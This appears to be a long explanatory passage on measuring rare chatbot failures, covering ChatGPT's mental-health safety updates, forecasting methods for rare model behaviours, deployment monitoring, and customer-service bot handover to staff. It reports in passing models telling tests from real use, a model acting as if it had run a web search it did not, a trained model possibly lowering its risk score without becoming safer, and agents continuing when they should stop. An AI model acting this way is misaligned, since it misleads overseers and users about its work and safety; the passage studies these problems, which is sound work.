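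### The October update and who graded it

OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It reported three kinds of evidence that the new version handled these conversations better:

| Area | Fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | Replies that passed automated tests, before and after | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians |
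|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, but the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. These psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They belonged to a network that OpenAI had assembled, and some members of the network also advised the company or wrote ideal replies for it, so this was not an outside audit. The clinicians also disagreed often. Pairs of them agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

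The clinicians also found a smaller improvement than the company's own measurements imply. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further 65% cut would leave about 26% of the original number (0.75 × 0.35), a fall of 74%, but the clinicians found a fall of 39%. The two measurements used different conversations, so they need not match, but the difference is a reason not to rely on automated grading alone.

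A percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad replies remain. OpenAI did not publish the rate in real use before or after the update.

### Long conversations

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after talking with ChatGPT at length. His parents sued OpenAI, and the October update came after their lawsuit. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the company published a blog post about mental health crises after The New York Times covered the case.

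In that post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the family or responding to their claims. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short, common exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its safety rules many messages later. This admission confirms that the weakness existed, but not that it caused Adam Raine's death, which is a question for the court.

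Long conversations would be a problem even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply to a person in crisis has a 99.9% chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 replies is unsafe is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. The small minority of users who return to the chatbot for hours give it the most opportunities to fail.

In October, OpenAI said its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a test of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further change, announced in May. A request can look harmless without the context of what the person said earlier, perhaps in a different chat, so a separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use these summaries for a limited time when there is a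 serious safety concern.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the rate of safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were in separate conversations. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes, and a mistaken note about a person could affect later conversations.

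### Why tests before release miss rare failures

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the chance that a test of 10,000 conversations contains none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would happen about 100 times a day at 10 million conversations a day. By the rule of three, a test would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure. A smaller test that catches the failure can overstate how common it is. For example, one failure in 10,000 conversations would suggest a rate ten times the true one.

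Developers therefore test models on difficult conversations, where failures are more common. OpenAI chose test conversations that were highly likely to produce bad replies, and it notes that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk from a small sample. The lead author and most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The method uses the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Two prompts may both pass an ordinary test, even though one would get a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion.

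The method has four steps:

1. For each prompt in the sample, estimate the probability p of a bad output, which the researchers call the elicitation probability. This can mean running the prompt many times and counting, or calculating the probability that the model writes one particular harmful sentence.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out S for each, the share of prompts that score higher. In a sample of 1,000, about one prompt in 1,000 reaches the top score.
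4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, and extend it to the score that only one prompt in n would exceed, which is ψ = −(log n + b) / a. Then convert that score back to a probability.

For a simplified example, take two points from a sample of 1,000 prompts instead of ten. The riskiest prompt has a 1% chance of a bad output, and the tenth riskiest has a 0.1% chance. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 4.6 and 6.9, so making the prompts ten times as rare multiplies −log p by two-thirds. If the line continues, the forecast for larger numbers of prompts is:

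| Number of prompts | Highest expected chance of a bad output |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the sample) | 1% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding a high value x is

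S(x) = 1 − e^(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β)

The constants μ and β set the distribution's position and spread. The logarithm of the approximation is −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues expected their scores to follow this distribution, partly by analogy with the smooth way language models improve with more training, though the analogy is only suggestive.

They also calculated the chance of at least one bad output if each of n prompts runs once:

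1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. A service can therefore be likely to produce a harmful answer even if no single prompt is likely to.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, using two Claude models and the base version of each. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

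The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by one order of magnitude or less, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method still did better than assuming that all the scores followed a bell curve, which gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The bell curve assumption also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it makes a model look safe to release.

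Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times and checked the answers for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid a shutdown, though a model's answers may not match its behavior.

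Like the Good-Turing estimate, the forecasts depend on later prompts coming from the same mix as the sample, which is unlikely if attackers adapt to the model or people find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues also tested extrapolation only up to a factor of about 1,000, but going from a test of 10,000 conversations to a year at 10 million a day requires a factor of 365,000.

### Later tests and extensions

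In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

They explain that the method works only if the line stays straight well beyond the sample and the sample includes the kinds of prompts that will turn out to be the most dangerous. The long tail makes the second condition hard to meet. If a dangerous kind makes up one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the safer prompts. A million prompts will include about 100. No forecasting formula can fix this if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

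Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its risk scores easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about three while barely changing the model. They tested this only on models much smaller than the leading chatbots and warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed for the forecast's first step. For a given prompt, the researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples.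 Ordinary sampling would have about a 5% chance of producing even one such answer in 500 attempts. Each estimate applies to one prompt and doesn't measure how often people send prompts like it.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into less rare steps. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those never seems to stop, the last group is one prompt in 1,000. Their method finds some prompts at each level and searches near them for the next, so it needs as few as 200 attempts. It can test a commercial model without access to its internals, but its prompts are artificial strings of words, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are not estimates of what will happen in real use.

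### Monitoring after release

The simplest way to monitor a model in use is to check a random sample of its conversations. This gives an unbiased estimate of how common a failure is, as long as the reviewers recognise it and the sample covers all users. But a sample of 10,000 conversations a day would contain a one-in-100,000 failure only about once every ten days, and about 1,000 such failures would occur in that time.

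Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, can check every conversation, but they catch only what their designers taught them to look for. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that some content had got past its filters because the classifier underestimated its severity. False alarms limit how sensitive a classifier can be. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 10 million daily conversations, people would have 10,000 harmless conversations to review each day. OpenAI says that after review it may ban a user, point to outside support or contact the police. In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

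User reports can reveal problems that nobody designed a classifier to detect. They work well when the user can tell that something went wrong, as with a wrong recipe. But someone whose delusion ChatGPT has just confirmed may be pleased with the answer, and a person in despair may close the window without reporting the problem. A relative may complain much later, or nobody may complain at all.

A fourth method replays real conversations on a new model before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are real, the new model is less likely to recognise that it is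 being tested. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests but labelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests.

The researchers compared their forecasts with what happened after four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Forecasts of the actual rate were generally within a factor of two to five. The results for GPT-5.4 in the areas covered by the October 2025 update were less encouraging:

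| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In all three rows, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate. The self-harm figures come from roughly ten bad replies for GPT-5.2 and 26 for GPT-5.4, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance. The rise in emotional dependence is too large to be due to chance, though changes in how people used ChatGPT may have contributed. The figures cover the "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, so they do not show that the default model lost its October gains.

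The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This happened 21 times as often as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

Other gaps will be harder to close. The replay excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well prefer a temporary chat for the subjects they find hardest to discuss. The replay also tests only one new reply, after a conversation the old model helped shape, so it may miss harm that the new model would cause gradually.

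The researchers also could not reliably detect very rare failures. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about three replies per 100,000 and their auditing software recognised it. At 10 million replies a day, a problem just below that rate would occur nearly 300 times a day. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

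### When it is acceptable to learn from failures

All four kinds of monitoring rely on a developer finding failures and correcting them. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the failures do before they are corrected. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only the system's average behaviour over a long period is important. In a high-stakes situation, a few bad decisions can do serious harm before anyone can retrain the system.

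He expresses this with three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes, ρ is the most that one bad decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions it makes before it can learn from a mistake. In a low-stakes setting, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always tries to do what people want, to roughly

ρ × k × √T

If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this loss grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. New kinds of cases will cause errors at first, but the developer can add them to the training data. Mathematicians have proved bounds like this only for learning systems simpler than neural networks, though Christiano thinks it is reasonable to expect something similar for neural networks.

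The bound is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system can do before it learns, is small compared with everything at stake. Seven weeks passed between the August version of GPT-5 and the October update. At 100 failures a day, a fault would cause 4,900 failures in that time. If each wasted five minutes of a user's time, the total would be about 400 hours, a tolerable loss while finding and fixing a fault in a popular product. But even one failure may be too many if it gives a suicidal person dangerous encouragement or rates an emergency as less urgent than it is, as ChatGPT Health did in some cases.

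A chatbot can face both low and high stakes within a minute, since a person may ask about dinner and then about suicide. A company that judges the product by its average performance treats both conversations as low-stakes. Emotional dependence is harder to classify because a single flattering reply does little damage, but thousands may gradually draw someone away from other people. Christiano warned that serious harm can build up through many small steps if people don't understand what the system is doing, so someone has to check individual replies and also measure their effect over months.

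Developers can sometimes reduce the harm a model's failures cause by changing how they release it. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that worked by itself for long periods and behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had missed. Because only a limited group was using the model and OpenAI was monitoring that use, the company could pause access, write new tests and strengthen the safeguards before restoring access. A limited release helps less with suicidal conversations, because pausing access afterward cannot undo harm to someone who was in crisis. Developers therefore need to learn as much as they can about these conversations from invented cases, where no real user receives a bad reply.

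## Handing unusual calls to a person

A company can limit the harm from an automated phone system's mistakes by passing difficult calls to its staff, as long as it still employs enough of them. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, but it reversed the decision a month later.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

The bot went live in June 2025. It asks callers about their problem and sends them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. A spokesperson said that automating simple queries let staff focus on "more complex customer queries that need empathy and experience". The bank confirmed the cuts to Reuters (2025) in late July, at most two months after the bot went live.

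The Finance Sector Union disputed the bank's reasons. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union said the bank had credited the bot with reducing calls by 2,000 a week, while staff were seeing more calls. According to the union's *WIN*, the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

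In August the bank told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The bank apologised, and the union said the 45 staff could keep their jobs, move within the bank or take the redundancy payment. The union also said managers had admitted they did not properly consider that a rise in calls would last for months. In its statement to the magazine, the bank did not mention call volumes or blame the bot.

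Neither side's statement gives weekly totals, and both claims could be true. If customers made 5,000 more calls a week and the bot handled 2,000 of them, the bank could report a reduction while staff had 3,000 more calls to answer. A union official later blamed the bot for the increase. In *An industry at risk*, McPherson writes that the bot could not direct calls effectively, so frustrated customers rang back repeatedly. This is plausible because one misdirected call can turn into three, but she gives no figures and the union was a party to the dispute.

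Even the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week seems small compared with the work of 45 people. If a call takes ten minutes of staff time, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours a week, which is the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. Each call would have to take 51 minutes to occupy 45 people. The bank may have expected larger savings later, or counted savings elsewhere.

The bank has continued to automate. By May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that hundreds of outsourced chat jobs had gone. If the bank counts a conversation as resolved whenever no employee joined it, the figure has the same weakness as containment, because it includes customers who gave up.

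### When a call is worth a person's time

A system should pass on a call when the expected cost of its mistakes is higher than the cost of a person's time. If p is the chance that the system gets the call wrong, E is the cost of an error and H is the cost of a person handling the call, it should hand over when

p × E > H, or p > H / E

If transferring a call to a person costs $8 and an error costs $400, a voice agent should transfer the call when its chance of error is above 8 / 400, or 2%. At 97% confidence, it should therefore transfer the call. For a question about opening hours, where a mistake might cost $20, the threshold is 40%. Using the same threshold for every call would send too many simple questions to staff or too few serious ones.

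The formula assumes that the person always gets the call right. If staff make mistakes on a share q of such calls, a handover only reduces the chance of an error from p to q, so the condition becomes p − q > H / E. If staff get 5% of these calls wrong, the threshold for p rises from 2% to 7%.

The threshold also depends on who pays for the error. Suppose the company loses only $50 of the $400, in refunds and repeat calls, and the customer loses the other $350. A company that considers only its own costs will set the threshold at 8 / 50, or 16%. It will keep every call with an error chance between 2% and 16% in the automated system, even though a handover would cost less than the expected harm to the company and customer combined.

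In practice, the company sets a minimum confidence, as AT&T did for its call router. A higher minimum means fewer calls for the system and usually fewer errors among those it keeps. For the invented system with 900,000 common calls and 100,000 unusual ones, the results might look like this:

| Minimum confidence | Share of calls the system keeps | Error rate on those calls | Error rate on the unusual calls it keeps |
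|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.8% | 60% |
| Moderate | 90.5% | 4.1% | 50% |
| High | 72% | 2.2% | 60% |

The high confidence minimum nearly halves the overall error rate compared with the moderate one, but the system becomes less accurate on the unusual calls it still handles. This happens when the system is more confident in some of its wrong answers than in its right ones, so a stricter minimum removes the right ones faster. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found this effect in image and text classifiers that could decline to answer. Declining generally raised average accuracy, which hid the problem. Declining worked well for models that were equally accurate across groups when they answered everything.

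Confidence is also hardest to check on unusual calls. Suppose the invented system reports 99% confidence on each of 100,000 calls. It gets 490 of the 98,000 common calls wrong and 600 of the 2,000 unusual ones. That is 1,090 errors, or 1.1%, so the system looks almost perfectly calibrated. But its error rate on the unusual calls is 30%, fifteen times the 2% threshold, and it passes none of them to a person.

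A company that changes its language model may have to set the minimum again. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which also treats handover as a choice between the cost of an error and the cost of labour, found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, and that the direction also varies by subject. Overconfident models acted on answers they should have handed over, while underconfident ones handed over work they could have done.

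### Whether models know when to stop

A model also has to detect when it lacks the information to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that had no definite answer. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or explain that the answer depends on it.

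The main measure was how often a model held back from a definite answer to an unanswerable question. The models were close to perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but they almost never held back on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did little better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning held back 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. Sometimes they gave a firm answer even though their reasoning included doubts, or they made up the missing detail.

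*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models seemed to distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones internally but did not act on the difference. If so, better detection of hard questions would fix only part of the problem.

In AbstentionBench, a carefully written instruction made models decline to answer more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubted that it fixed the underlying weakness. The exact scores are a poor guide to current products because the models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the language model that graded the replies agreed with human graders 88% of the time.

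Newer models have a related weakness. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks in industrial quality control, where an analyst must check that the measuring equipment is reliable before analysing its readings, and must stop or change course if it is not. The benchmark includes pairs of tasks that pose the same decision with different data, so that continuing is right in one and wrong in the other. On these paired decisions, the models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should not have.

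The tasks that required a change of course are the most similar to handing a call to a person. In 234 first attempts at these tasks, the models completed the correct alternative six times. In 216 attempts, they went on to calculate how well a manufacturing process met its specifications, even though an earlier check had ruled that calculation out.

Under the strict scoring, one forbidden calculation counted as a failure even if the model didn't use it in its final report. Human experts who reviewed a sample of reports estimated that the models acted on invalid evidence in 47% (range 31% to 61%) of the decisions where they should have stopped or diverted. In that sample, the gap between the two kinds of decision was 73 points under the strict scoring and 25 points by the experts' judgment.

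Telling the models that a justified stop counted as finishing the job had mixed effects. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% when it should have stopped, but fell from 82% to 67% when it should have continued. The other 12 models stayed below 50% when they should have stopped. In a smaller experiment, stating the statistical rules explicitly raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy by 25 points when it should have stopped, with almost no loss when it should have continued. The same wording lowered Astra's accuracy by 42 points when it should have continued.

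These tests did not involve phone calls, so the percentages do not indicate how often a voice agent will fail to hand over. Rates were also much better on a small set of genetics tasks. The more useful finding for call centres is that a model took the wrong route in 201 of the 272 decisions where it had correctly calculated the value that should have stopped it. A company that asks a voice agent to judge its own confidence should not assume that the agent will act on a low score. Ordinary software outside the model can force the transfer instead.

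Systems built for handover can do better. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right team. It reports that more than 90% of the agent's handovers were necessary (precision) and that the agent made more than 90% of the necessary handovers (recall). The developers evaluated the agent themselves, and they measured its classification accuracy on invented scenarios.

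Even those rates leave many errors on a busy line. If 100,000 of a million calls need a person, 90% recall leaves 10,000 of those callers with the machine, and 90% precision results in 10,000 unnecessary handovers. At the earlier prices, the unnecessary handovers cost $80,000, and the missed calls cost $4 million if each one leads to an error.

### What automation leaves to the staff

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the person who takes over may be badly prepared. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated what they could and left the other tasks to operators. Operators who seldom control a process by hand lose the skill and recall less of what they know about it. When the automation fails, they also need time to work out what state the process is in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated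 systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Unlike operators who spend hours watching a machine, call-centre staff get plenty of practice with hard calls if the bot sends them only those. But new staff learn the products and the software from easy calls, and an employee who starts with bereavements and frozen accounts misses that stage. Staff also become unfamiliar with any kind of call that the bot usually handles, because they may see it only when the bot has already failed.

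The customer's mood at the handoff matters too. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, compared chats begun by an AI agent with chats handled entirely by people. When a person took over because the agent had reached a technical limit, the chats took longer, but customers rated the service about as highly as in the all-human chats and were about as likely to need to contact the company again. When a person took over because software had detected frustration, the chats were also longer, and the results were worse on both measures.

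Workers could also step in before the software alerted them. In those chats, they resolved customers' problems effectively and partly reversed the decline in customers' mood. This suggests that companies should hand customers over to staff early, and that waiting for three failed attempts makes the job harder for staff. The comparison is not conclusive, because frustrated customers may have had harder problems to begin with, and workers may have chosen chats they thought they could resolve.

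Managers can overestimate how much work a bot removes. Suppose a small team takes 80 easy calls a day at four minutes each and 20 hard ones at 15 minutes each, for a total of 620 minutes. A bot then takes 75 of the easy calls. Staff now answer 75% fewer calls, but the time they spend on calls falls by only 48%, to 320 minutes. A manager who cuts the team by three-quarters will leave it with about half the people it needs.

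The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, shows how a staff shortage can keep callers from reaching a person. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the number of phone agents fell by 22% in the year to March 2025, while calls rose by 30%. In autumn 2024 the agency resumed sending some callers to automated services with no option to speak to anyone, and it sent 8.6 million calls to these services during the fiscal year. Answered calls took about 16 minutes on average, up from ten in 2019–20, though the auditors did not attribute this increase to automation.

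Staffing for ordinary days also leaves nobody to spare in a surge, as Waymo found when its cars overwhelmed its remote staff. Commonwealth Bank decided on its cuts before the bot had run for a full year, so it had not seen how the bot handled problems that come up once a year. A company can keep its staff until it has that evidence, but it pays for both the bot and the people until then.

### Human service fails on unusual problems too

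The case for handover depends on the person doing better than the automated system, and Dan Luu argues in *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans* (2015, updated 2023) that people often don't. He writes that critics compare AI with an ideal employee, but many service jobs go to apathetic people in badly designed organisations who, like the automated systems, follow mechanical rules and cope badly with anything unusual.

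Luu's main example is booking an MRI of his jaw, which hurt when he talked. The hospital first tried to book a scan of his pituitary gland. It then rejected his dentist's referral form, which carried instructions that no outside dentist could legally follow, and at first refused to phone the dentist. Staff also offered him times that clashed with appointments already in the hospital's system. Luu lists 32 steps from the pain to the booking. He thinks a well-designed computer system could be better than people at passing a hard problem to someone who can solve it.

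The Canadian auditors measured how often people fail, which one patient's experience can't establish. They phoned the tax agency with general questions and received accurate answers to 17% of those about individual taxes, 56% about benefits and 54% about business taxes. They also put six questions to the agency's chatbot, which got two right, and to publicly available AI tools, which got five right. On general tax questions, the phone staff may well have been less accurate than the public AI tools, though five right out of six is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

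The same audit contains strong evidence for human staff. In a sample of the agency's recorded calls, agents accurately answered 93% of questions about a particular person's tax account and 98% of those about a particular person's benefits. About 80% of the calls that agents answered were of this kind. A public chatbot cannot answer such questions because it cannot see the account. On general questions about individual taxes, agents were accurate 50% of the time in the recordings, which was higher than on the auditors' test questions, so the test questions may have been harder than usual.

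The agency had given its agents little reason to be accurate. Accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule counted for 45%. The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it had surveyed callers from fewer than 2% of answered calls and none who had failed to reach an agent. Human service therefore has silent failures like Emma's.

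Callers dislike both bots that misunderstand them and long waits on hold. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent*, reports a poll of 1,001 US adults in which 25.9% named a bot that didn't understand them as their worst customer service experience, and 22.8% named long hold times. Parloa, which sells AI agents, commissioned the poll, so the result deserves little weight.

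A fair comparison would randomly assign similar callers to a voice agent, a person, or a voice agent with handover to a person, with the same budget for each. It would then measure the share of all callers, including those who hung up or never got through, whose problem was solved within, say, 30 days. For example, if 30% of callers hang up while waiting for a person and staff solve 90% of the remaining calls, the human line helps 63% of callers. A voice agent that answers at once and solves 70% of calls helps more people overall, even if it helps almost none of those with unusual problems.

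Studies therefore have to report results separately for each kind of caller and problem, and should include the harm from errors and the time people spent on repeat calls. The Alibaba study comes closest to this design because it compared AI chats with human ones and tracked repeat contacts. But its groups of escalated chats depended on how each conversation went, and it covered only one company's online chat.

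### Laws on reaching a person

Lawmakers have tried two approaches: giving every caller the right to speak to a person, and requiring companies to adjust their service for disabled people.

| Law or proposal | Requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer services | Offer a person to any caller who asks, and answer 95% of those requests in under three minutes on average | In force since December 2025, with 12 months for companies to adapt |
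| US Keep Call Centers in America Act | Tell callers if they are dealing with AI, and transfer them on request to a person in the United States | A Senate bill from July 2025, which lapses if Congress does not pass it by January 2027 |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Make reasonable adjustments where a service puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage | In force |
| Americans with Disabilities Act rules | Make automated phone systems work in real time with text phones and relay services | In force |

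The Spanish law prohibits large companies and providers of basic services, such as electricity and water, from offering a machine as the only form of contact. It is too early to measure its effect because companies are still within the adaptation period. The US bill is mainly a response to companies moving jobs abroad, so it would require more than a right to reach a person. An earlier federal plan went further in one way, by proposing to let people reach a person by pressing a single button. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates how banks treat customers, announced in August 2024 that it would write this rule, but President Biden's administration left office without issuing it.

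Canada's experience suggests that a waiting-time rule could encourage organisations to block calls. In 2017 its tax agency had set itself a standard of answering 80% of calls within two minutes, and auditors found that it met the standard by blocking many calls before they joined the queue. The agency later relaxed the standard to 65% within 15 minutes, but answered only 18% of calls in that time in 2024–25. A Spanish company might also improve its figures by making its phone system less likely to recognise a request for a person. None of these rules measures whether callers get correct answers.

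The objection to a general right to speak to a person is its cost. If 10% of a million callers ask for a person and each call takes $8 of staff time, the company pays $800,000, which it may pass on in higher prices. A three-minute limit on waiting raises the cost, because staff have to be free when calls arrive and are sometimes idle. People with simple questions may also skip the bot out of habit, as patients did at Gordon House, and lengthen the queue for everyone who needs help.

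The right to reach a person pays for itself if it prevents a $400 error for 2% of the callers who ask, or 2,000 people. That may be easy, since callers who ask for a person often know something about the problem that the software's confidence score does not reflect. Making it a legal right can also correct the company's incentives, since the customer may bear most of the $400.

Disability law costs less to comply with because it covers fewer people, and it takes expense into account. A British company only has to do what is reasonable, and US rules excuse a business from measures that would be an undue burden. The British duty is also anticipatory, so a company has to consider disabled customers' needs before anyone complains. A surgery's bypass list is one way to meet that duty.

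But the duty does not help customers like John McGing, who had an unusual problem but no disability. It is also hard to enforce, because a disabled customer in England who cannot get past a phone bot generally has to bring a claim in the county court. The duty covered Judith Butterfield, but she still ended up changing surgeries.
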